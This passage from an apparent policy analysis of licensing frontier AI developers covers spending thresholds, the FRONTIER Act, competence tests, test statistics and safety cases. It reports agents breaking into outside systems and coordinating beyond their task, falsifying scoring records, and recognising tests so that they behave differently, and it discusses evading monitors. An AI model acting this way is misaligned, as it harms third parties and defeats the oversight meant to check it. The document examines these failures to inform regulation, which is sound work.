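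Companies also change more slowly than models, and legislators with no technical training can understand a spending threshold. A high threshold exempts small companies and lets officials concentrate on a few large ones. Applying the threshold to companies also avoids arguments about whether an update is a "new model", because a company's duties continue whatever it calls its products.

A company could try to stay below the line by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be easy to spot. That seems right for subsidiaries but is less convincing for a company like Google, where officials would have to separate frontier research from the AI behind advertising and search.

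The sample wording could also leave courts with much the same problem it was supposed to avoid, which is that AGI has no agreed definition. It covers research meant to produce reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company could dispute whether its work had such an ambitious aim.

A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models. If a group spending $20 million could build a system that helped people make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own, and that society would have to invest heavily in protecting its infrastructure.

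Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of thresholds based on general features of a company, such as its number of employees. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, while a large manufacturer may only be experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending would exempt the manufacturer, but it would also miss a frugal developer like DeepSeek. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore stronger on what a permit should cover than on who should need one. Once the law covers a developer, officials should look at the whole organisation.

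### The FRONTIER Act

The House bill discussed earlier, which includes a power to suspend dangerous models, uses both compute and company size to define what it covers. It would not require a licence, but a licensing law would also have to define its scope.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. They split it up because it might have had to go through eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

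One of those sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the bill to move in September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after the Hugging Face break-in, he also wanted to add language on keeping models contained. In mid-September, Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November.

The partnership then came under strain. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill under which states could keep laws stricter than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was not yet public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, adds that the new version would require more reports of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with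 little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The July bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so either of them would have to introduce a new one.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is still the best guide to whom the law might cover. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Including this later training closes one of the gaps in older definitions, but the text doesn't specify whether discarded attempts or failed runs count. It sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

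| Tier | Frontier model | Revenue | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained one or begun to | Any | Any |
| Large | Same | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | Same | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Every developer in the table would have some reporting duties. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits, and very large ones would need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation.

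Scott Franklin, another sponsor, told Ripon Advance that the bill recognised that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The June draft had a simpler line. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft covered companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue.

### A laboratory with no revenue

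To enter either of the upper tiers, large or very large, a developer must meet both a revenue condition and a spending condition. Suppose a laboratory raises $30 billion from investors and spends it all in three years on a single enormous model. It has spent three times what the very large tier requires, but if it has sold nothing, it qualifies for neither tier because it has no revenue.

It would still be a frontier developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that such developers must publish a report on a model before or when they deploy it. The bill defines deployment as making the model available to third parties, so a laboratory that used its model only internally would not have to publish one. It would have to report serious incidents, and the government could still intervene in an emergency, but it would not need a safety framework or an auditor.

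Such a laboratory is plausible. When Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, he said that the company would release nothing until it had built safe superintelligence.

The gap would narrow once such a laboratory began selling, since a successful product could earn $50 million within weeks. But by then the laboratory might have been using a dangerous model for months. Officials might also try to count interest on its unspent cash, because the bill doesn't define "gross revenues". A subsidiary of a rich company would have more trouble escaping, since the revenue of affiliates counts. The definition of an affiliate still needs repair, because it covers only control "through an intermediary", and a lawyer could argue that this leaves out a laboratory that its parent owns directly.

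The revenue condition does little to protect small companies, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI isn't small and can afford an auditor. When a law joins its conditions with "and", a developer can escape by staying below any one of them. Anthropic's own proposal avoids this problem by using "or". As Baker Botts describe it, the rules would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion, so a developer of such models would have to stay below both thresholds to escape.

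Under section 3(f) of the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but nothing in the section allows a reduction. The Under Secretary must review at least every two years whether an increase is warranted.

This protects small developers from a regulator that wants to expand its reach. But the same section requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover whoever presents a catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms. If those advances made models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the Under Secretary could not include them unless Congress changed the law. Allowing the Under Secretary to lower the thresholds, subject to a vote in Congress, would address both concerns.

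### Internal use and public release

Release is the easiest event for a regulator to observe, and it is the last chance to stop an open-weight model from spreading. A law can also base the line on the number of users after release. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets regulators consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Counting users would catch a widely used model whose failure could disrupt many organisations, even if training it took little compute. But developers of open-weight models may not know how many people use them.

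As Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, a rule that begins at release doesn't cover theft or internal use of a model before then. A company could use an unreleased model to write code, run its security systems and design the next model. A developer could also delay when the rule applies by calling an early launch an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act doesn't count access that a developer gives third parties mainly to develop or evaluate a model as a release, and this exception has no limit on the number of testers.

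Requiring permission before internal use would close part of this gap, but it is hard to tell when testing ends and use begins. An engineer who asks a new model to repair some software may be doing both. A workable rule could require permission before the model gets access to the company's real code, its security systems or the internet, even if the company calls this testing. Inspectors could check computer records for such access, but only from inside the company. The rule would still come too late to prevent theft of the model's weights during training.

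The safest time to require permission is before a large training run, with further approval before internal use and again before release. A developer should have to apply if it plans a training run above a set amount of compute or annual AI spending above a set sum. At today's scale, 10^26 operations and $1 billion would be reasonable starting figures. The regulator could then use test results to decide how strict the conditions should be, and could extend the requirement to smaller developers whose models proved dangerous. The EU already has a version of this last power. Its regulators can consider a model's abilities and reach as well as its training compute, and a scientific panel can alert them to risky models that fall below the compute threshold.

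## How to judge a developer's competence

When a developer has to apply for permission, officials need a way to tell whether it can do the work safely. Governments already examine applicants in other dangerous trades, and they usually examine the organisation separately from the product. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves a manufacturer to build copies of it. An airline that buys one needs its own certificate before it can carry passengers.

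### What reactors, airlines and banks have to show

Under the long-standing rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an applicant for an operating licence must be "technically and financially qualified" to run the plant. It must show that it has, or can reasonably expect to get, enough money to cover its operating costs, and it must estimate those costs for each of the first five years. Electric utilities are exempt from the financial requirement because they can recover their costs from customers through regulated prices. The people who operate the controls need their own licences, for which they take a written exam and a practical test.

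Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation pays particular attention to in-house knowledge. Its standard site licence requires the operator to have enough money and staff to operate safely, and to control any reorganisation that might affect safety. Under its guidance, the operator should also be an "intelligent customer", which means it may hire contractors, but its own staff must know what work the plant needs and be able to specify it, supervise it and judge the result. The operator keeps a record of the posts and skills it needs, so inspectors can see when it has made too many staff redundant.

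The FAA requires an airline to have a qualified director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector. A director of operations, for example, must hold an airline transport pilot certificate and generally needs three years of relevant management experience in the past six. The airline must tell the FAA within ten days when one of these posts is vacated or filled by someone new. It also has to show that it can operate its aircraft. When it introduces a new type, it generally has to complete at least 50 hours of proving flights without ordinary passengers, even though the FAA has already approved the design.

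A British bank needs the regulators' approval before a senior manager starts work. The Financial Conduct Authority's handbook lists the main considerations as honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities and can face personal penalties for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the area it covers. This regime replaced a weaker one, under which the regulator had approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank. In 2013 Flowers told a committee of MPs that the bank had £3 billion in assets, when it had £47 billion.

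These rules suggest judging an AI developer by whether it understands its own models, can measure their dangerous abilities, protects their weights from theft, lets its safety staff halt development, and has enough money and insurance to survive a failure.

### Understanding its own models

A reactor operator can calculate how the core will respond when staff move a control rod, but no AI developer understands its models that well. Smith observed in 2024 that even leading developers discovered new abilities and safety problems after release. An examiner therefore has to look for partial knowledge, and one way is to ask for predictions. Before a large training run, the developer would file estimates of how the model will score on a set of tests, including tests of dangerous skills, and the examiner would later compare them with the results. A developer that keeps misjudging its models has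 a weak case for making much larger ones.

An examiner should also ask what the developer has learned about its own training. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that its models write before they answer, to catch misbehaviour. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway, so OpenAI tries to avoid such rewards. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it disclosed that it had accidentally used them to train some of its released models. It said that it had fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that monitoring had become less effective. OpenAI deserves credit for looking for the fault and reporting it, though it would have been better to find it before release.

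A list of research papers is a weak answer. It shows that the company employs good researchers, but they may not have worked on the model. The same survey asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number in its published answer, and it was "10+". A company that builds on someone else's open-weight model should face harder questions, since it may be as dependent on others as a reactor operator that can't judge its contractors' work.

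A developer can game this part of the test by choosing which behaviour to explain and rehearsing the explanation. The examiner should therefore pick the behaviour and question the engineers who trained the model, not the staff who wrote the application. Predictions also have to be specific enough that they could turn out wrong.

### Measuring dangerous abilities

American clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose contents they don't know, so that regulators can check their answers. An examiner could give a developer's evaluation team a similar test, using a model with a hidden aim or a planted dangerous skill. In an exercise Anthropic ran in 2025, three of four teams found the aim that researchers had trained into a model. The fourth team failed, but it could only query the model and had no access to the weights or training data.

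The examiner should also ask for full records of the developer's ordinary tests. The records should show that testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities by using a version not trained to refuse requests, giving it good tools and plenty of time, and retraining it for the dangerous task. For the most worrying skills, the developer should run a human uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship models it assessed.

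A weak applicant would offer test scores from the public version of its model. Refusals lower those scores, but anyone who gets past the safeguards may still be able to use the abilities being tested.

OpenAI told the survey that it had not retrained GPT-5.5 for dangerous tasks before release. It thought testing a version without refusals was enough because it doesn't release the model's weights. That is reasonable as long as nobody steals them, so an examiner can't accept OpenAI's evaluation without also checking how well it secures the weights.

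Developers can game evaluations by defining the risks narrowly or testing one version and releasing another. Google DeepMind reported "very minor" changes between the version of Gemini 3.1 Pro it tested and the one it released, and said the summary published with the model had not mentioned them. The changes were probably harmless, but the applicant shouldn't be the only one to decide what counts as minor. Smith would have developers repeat their evaluations at regular intervals during training, before release and afterwards, which would make it harder to release an untested version.

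### Keeping the weights from thieves

The security levels mentioned earlier come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and considered which attackers could use each. It then defined five security levels by the attacks each should withstand.

| Security level | Attack it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
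|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The same powers' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

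A stolen model is cheap to run, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens by RAND's estimate. But large models take a long time to copy if the company limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. At one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model takes 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. Most staff can also work through an interface that runs the model without letting them copy it.

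The examiner should ask who can read the weights directly, and should hire a team to try to steal a dummy file from every place the developer stores the weights, including its partners' clouds. A general certificate of office security is weak evidence that the developer could stop a targeted attack on one very valuable file.

Companies' public claims are hard to compare with RAND's levels. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard should stop most criminals and ordinary insiders but wasn't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. That standard falls partly short of level 3, which covers insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to specify how much protection a model should have as it becomes more capable, but the framework is a plan and doesn't show what protection the company has in place.

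A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing security level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of level 4. The speaker stressed that the companies don't state this publicly. No leading developer appears to claim level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to set requirements for that level, and assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The Institute for Progress' *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach it.

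An authority that required level 5 today would probably license nobody. Level 3 is a reasonable minimum for a model that criminals would want. A model that would be a priority target for a hostile state needs a higher level, and its developer shouldn't train it until those defences are ready.

A developer can game the test by defining its most dangerous attackers as out of scope, or by protecting the weights but not the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways this knowledge can leak, and notes that a short conversation or a glance at a screen may be enough.

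### Safety staff who can stop work

An American airline's flight can leave only if the captain and a dispatcher on the ground both believe it will be safe. Neither can overrule the other, and the airline's chief executive can't overrule either. An AI developer should likewise name somebody who can stop a training run or a release and whom no executive can privately overrule.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found few arrangements like this. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind it is unclear who could halt a release if senior executives objected, and Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions. The reviewers found no defined decision-maker in xAI's framework. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, which is closer to an airline's director of safety, though an examiner would still need to see what happens when the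 officer and the chief executive disagree.

The best evidence is a record of when safety staff asked for a delay, who opposed it, and what the company did. The examiner can also order an unannounced drill and time how long the company takes to halt a run. OpenAI said in the survey that it could rapidly roll back a model worldwide, and that it had done so in 2025 when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users. That rollback shows that the mechanism works, but the product was embarrassing the company, and halting a profitable one would be harder.

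An advisory committee that reports to the chief executive is a weak answer, however distinguished its members. A company can also comply on paper by appointing somebody who will never say no, or by staging a few short delays to impress the examiner. The company should therefore have to keep paying the officer for a fixed period if it dismisses them, and should tell the authority within ten days if the officer leaves, as the FAA requires. Other staff need a safe way to complain. The reviewers found that Meta had enforced an agreement not to criticise the company, which undermined a whistleblowing policy that looked reasonable in writing.

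Safety staff can be wrong too, and an absolute veto might block harmless work for years. The chief executive could have the right to appeal to the board and then to the authority, with the reasons in writing.

### Money and insurance

American reactor owners carry $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the other reactor owners have to contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total coverage to about $16 billion. Owners must also carry insurance that pays for making a damaged plant safe and cleaning it up, and set money aside to dismantle each plant at the end of its life.

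An AI developer should show that it could pay for security and safety staff for several years if its investors withdrew, and for an orderly shutdown after that. It should also have a plan for its model weights in case it goes bankrupt. Creditors will want to sell the weights, and the highest bidder may be someone who couldn't get a licence. An escrow arrangement in which a trusted third party takes control of the weights and deletes surplus copies would reduce that danger.

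A high valuation is poor evidence of financial strength, because it can collapse after an accident, just when the developer needs the money. Promised investment may also vanish, or come as cloud computing credit that the developer can't use to pay victims. The developer might put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, or buy an insurance policy that excludes the most likely kinds of harm. Examiners should read the policy's exclusions and insist on a guarantee from the parent company.

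Insurance is useful for serious but limited failures, such as a model that shuts down several hospitals' computers, but no insurer could cover a global catastrophe. Insurers may also notice bad practice, because their own money is at stake. A developer that passes this part has shown that it can pay for a limited failure, but it may still be unable to prevent one.

### Grading developers from public evidence

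The AI Safety Index is the closest thing to a public test of competence. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The Future of Life Institute gathered public documents, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June, and five of the companies answered its survey.

Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, then gave letter grades for the areas they knew best. They judged each company against a fixed standard and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six area scores to get an overall score between 0 and 4.3.

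| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
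| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The weakest area is existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The three leaders scored above the rest mainly because of their research, but the reviewers still found that they had "no explicit safety strategy". The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios read these changes as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

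A licensing authority should require an AI developer to pass all five parts of the test, just as it should not certify an airline that has excellent pilots but dreadful mechanics. It shouldn't average the results, as the index does with its areas. If Anthropic's score for existential safety fell to zero, its overall score would drop only to about 2.4, and it would keep its C+.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true. It couldn't check, for example, Z.ai's claim to have made every emergency preparation on the survey's list, including a live drill in the past year. Nor could it assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish that information. Low grades may reflect secrecy as much as incompetence, particularly for the four companies that didn't answer the survey.

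The institute isn't neutral either. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the survey. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but a company could fail both and still be good at building safe systems. The individual experts' grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether the panel agreed or whether the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind means anything. An official examiner with the power to enter offices and demand records could overcome most of these limits.

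### When nobody knows how to do the work safely

All five parts of the test rest on the assumption that somebody could pass, which may be false for superintelligence. Surgeons can examine a trainee because they know how to perform the operation themselves, but nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control. Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the AI Safety Index, yet one of the index's reviewers called its plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". If nobody has the skill, even the most diligent applicant would be unqualified, and a certificate of competence would mislead the public.

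The usual reply is that an authority can certify a developer's competence for a limited task and widen the certification in steps. A new pilot may fly a small aircraft in good weather long before an airline trusts them with 300 passengers. A reactor owner needs one permission to build and another to operate, and can first test a new reactor at a small fraction of full power. An AI developer could similarly get a licence for models up to a certain size and for certain uses, and apply to extend it once it has a good record.

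Suppose a developer has a licence for training runs of 10^26 operations and wants to reach 10^28, a hundredfold increase. If each new run may use at most three times as much compute as the last, the developer needs five steps, because four would allow only an 81-fold increase. With six months of tests and supervised use after each step, the authority would have two and a half years of evidence before it let the developer go beyond 10^28. It could refuse the next step at any stage without shutting down the systems it had already approved.

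This is a good way to handle models whose dangers grow gradually. It is also how physicists started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. Enrico Fermi had a colleague withdraw a control rod a little at a time, calculated how far the neutron count should rise at each step, and checked the result before going further. But Fermi could use theory to predict where the chain reaction would begin to sustain itself, while AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting how much training would produce a system they can't control.

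A small increase in compute may produce a large increase in ability, especially if a better training method arrives at the same time. A developer's good record with weaker models may also be little evidence that it can handle stronger ones. For example, a model that can't deceive its testers will pass an honesty test only if it behaves honestly, but one that can recognise a test might pass by behaving differently during it. New models could also arrive too quickly for an examiner to assess if AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors.

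Aviation could learn from its mistakes. Mark and Scher note that Congress created the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The crash killed 128 people, but the industry survived and improved. Nobody could count on a second attempt after losing control of a superintelligent system, so developers can't rely on trial and error for the step that matters most.

A licence should therefore have a ceiling based on abilities as well as compute. It might forbid a developer to continue if a model can improve its own successors without human help, or if outside testers can no longer tell when it is hiding an ability. Above that ceiling, the authority should refuse every applicant until somebody produces a method of control that independent experts can test. For superintelligence this amounts to a temporary ban, and the authority should say so publicly so that companies don't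 spend billions preparing for a licence that nobody can yet get.

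## How to judge a developer's reliability

A competent developer can still be unreliable. Its engineers may know how to seal a test environment but leave a connection open anyway, or its directors may promise to stop at a certain point and then carry on. An authority therefore has to ask whether the developer's systems behave as intended and whether the organisation does what it said it would. Tests help to assess the systems, but to judge the organisation, the authority needs a record of what it promised, what went wrong and how it responded.

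### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a developer claims that its agent hardly ever breaks into a computer without permission. It runs the agent *n* times and sees no break-ins. If the true rate of break-ins is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out any rate so high that this chance would be below 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out is the 95% upper bound, which for large *n* is about

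*p* = 3 / *n*.

If an agent completes 300 test runs without failing, the developer can support a claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, it takes about 47,000. No number of clean runs can prove that the agent will never fail, even if it never does.

If customers ran this agent a million times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 failures a day. People could tolerate that many clumsy answers, but not that many break-ins.

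Checking only a sample of test runs can miss rare failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. An examiner who picked 10,000 of those runs at random would have had a 64% chance of finding none of the six. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

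### Why 30,000 tests may count for far fewer

The formula assumes that runs are independent, which is rarely true of AI tests. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same exercise, in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. A tester would have repeated the fault each time they ran that exercise, and would have missed most of the failures without it.

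Survey statisticians have a correction for this. If a developer runs each task *m* times, and *r* measures how closely runs of the same task resemble one another (from 0 for not at all to 1 for exactly), then *n* runs are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Take 300 tasks with 100 runs each, and let *r* be 0.1. The 30,000 runs are then worth about 2,750, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900.

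Runs can also influence one another directly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research into OpenAI to study the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, some after noting that it was outside their task. The 1,200 agents cannot be counted as separate trials, because one agent's misconduct made misconduct by the others more likely.

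The failures also clustered around particular tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of the company's models had ever correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the exercise. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. A developer that tested its agents only on solvable tasks might have collected tens of thousands of clean runs and learned little about how the agents behave when stuck.

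Test results also depend on how the model is set up. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the computers around it, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Good behavior in the customer version is therefore weak evidence about the version staff use in research, and an alarming result in research may exaggerate the danger to customers. Examiners should ask for separate trials in each setting where the model will work.

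### Models that recognise tests

The inference is weaker still if the model can detect tests. Suppose it detects nine tests out of ten and behaves well whenever it does. Then only 3,000 of 30,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, so the bound is 1 in 1,000. If it detects every test, none of the runs are evidence of that behaviour.

The agents in the OpenAI exercise reasoned at length about how the software would score them. They wrongly believed that it would check the record of their work for cheating, and METR found that they researched ways to falsify that record. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they succeeded in falsifying small parts of it. An examiner therefore needs a copy of the records that the model can't alter.

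The opposite mistake, taking a real situation for a test, can also cause harm. Anthropic had incorrectly told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. One of them, Mythos 5, reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that everything around it was staged, went ahead, and did real damage.

Testers can make their exercises more realistic and compare the results with monitored everyday use. Anthropic is also rerunning the models with small changes to the environment and examining their internal workings for signs of what they believed. These methods can expose a model that behaves differently during testing, but none gives a number that an examiner could substitute for *n* in the formula.

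### Safety cases

Test counts alone can't show whether a system is safe, so developers have begun to use safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace the method to older safety-critical industries in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents safety cases as one way to do so.

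Suppose a developer wants an agent to do 10,000 software repair jobs a day on its internal network. The developer's safety case starts with the claim that the agent will break into an outside computer less than once in five years. This claim is precise enough to be proved wrong.

The argument is the reason the claim should hold. A break-in can happen only if the agent attempts one, the barriers around it fail, and the monitoring software misses the attempt.

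The developer has seen no break-in attempts in 30,000 runs, so it assumes an attempt in at most 1 job in 10,000. A team that attacked the barriers got through in 1 of 100 tries. The monitor missed 1 in 20 of the attempts that engineers staged. Multiplying the three rates gives 1 break-in per 20 million jobs, or one every five and a half years, which just satisfies the claim.

The reviewer then questions the argument. Multiplying the figures assumes that the barriers and the monitor fail independently, but an agent skilled enough to get past the barriers may also know how to avoid the monitor. If the monitor always failed when the barriers did, there would be a break-in every million jobs, or between three and four a year. The developer would have to test the monitor on agents that had already escaped, or give the agent less access.

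A case like this might have exposed one of the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had monitoring software that read its models' reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. A reviewer who asked for the monitor's logs from the tests would have found none. The reviewer would have been less likely to find the flaws that the agents used in the sandbox (the isolated environment), because OpenAI had already tested it and nobody knew the flaws existed.

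Anthropic has sketched what safety cases might look like, and suggests that a full one could run to hundreds of pages. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, but would ideally like a safety case to put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation would ideally be a full safety case, covering technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misbehaviour. But it calls full cases an "aspirational north star", because new and unexpected behaviour appears at each level of ability, which makes AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor. The proposal is therefore stricter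 about when developers must produce documentation than about how convincing it must be.

The timing is sensible because the Hugging Face agents came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before it reached the public.

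*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that the approach is premature. If auditors can block only the deployment of a dangerous model, they do nothing about other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research methods, and they may act too late. OpenAI's proposal partly answers this because it applies during training. It is harder to answer Westover's other objection, that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Companies will be under pressure to continue, so reviewers may approve weak arguments and make dangerous work look respectable.

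That objection is a reason to refuse permission by default when the safety argument fails. It is a weaker reason to do without safety cases, because the authority learns something useful even when a company can't write a good one. The danger is greatest when the company judges its own case, and the authority can avoid that by requiring an outsider to agree before the company goes ahead.

### How much risk is acceptable

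A safety case needs a standard for what counts as "safe enough." In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a highly capable model, but its standard includes no number, and its managers decide what is sufficient.

Under the FRONTIER Act, private bodies licensed by the government, called independent verification organisations, would apply a different test. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a very large developer must reduce risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful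 human oversight, or a loss of control.

Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical safety targets that don't depend on how useful the aircraft or reactor is. Under the FAA's guidance for airliners, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator expects the risk of an accident that kills 100 or more people to be below 1 in 100,000 a year at any site, and wants operators to reduce it further where they reasonably can.

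The two kinds of standard can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a model would save 20,000 lives a year through better medicine, but has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that kills a million people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives a year, half the number saved, so an assessor who multiplies probability by harm would pass the model under the FRONTIER Act's test. The model would fail under the British nuclear limit, because 1% is a thousand times higher than 1 in 100,000.

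A model could also pass the fixed limit but fail the test of benefits. If it had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people, the expected loss would be one life a year. That is a tenth of the risk the nuclear limit allows, but it would hardly be justified for a chatbot that does nothing useful.

The FRONTIER Act's test is easier for optimistic developers to pass because it allows them to create more danger when they expect larger benefits, and they know more about their models than the assessor does. The people who benefit may also not be the people at risk. A fixed limit on danger avoids both problems, so it is closer to terms that people exposed to a grave risk could reasonably accept.

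Nobody can yet show that a frontier model meets a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe. If customers run a model a million times a day, a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year allows one catastrophe in 36.5 trillion runs. By the formula for clean tests, the developer would need about 110 trillion runs without a failure, which would take 300,000 years at a million a day. Aircraft makers can't fly three billion test hours either, so they combine the measured failure rates of parts with an analysis of how the parts work together, and add backups. A model's weights don't divide into parts with known failure rates, so an AI developer can do this only for the barriers and monitors around the model.

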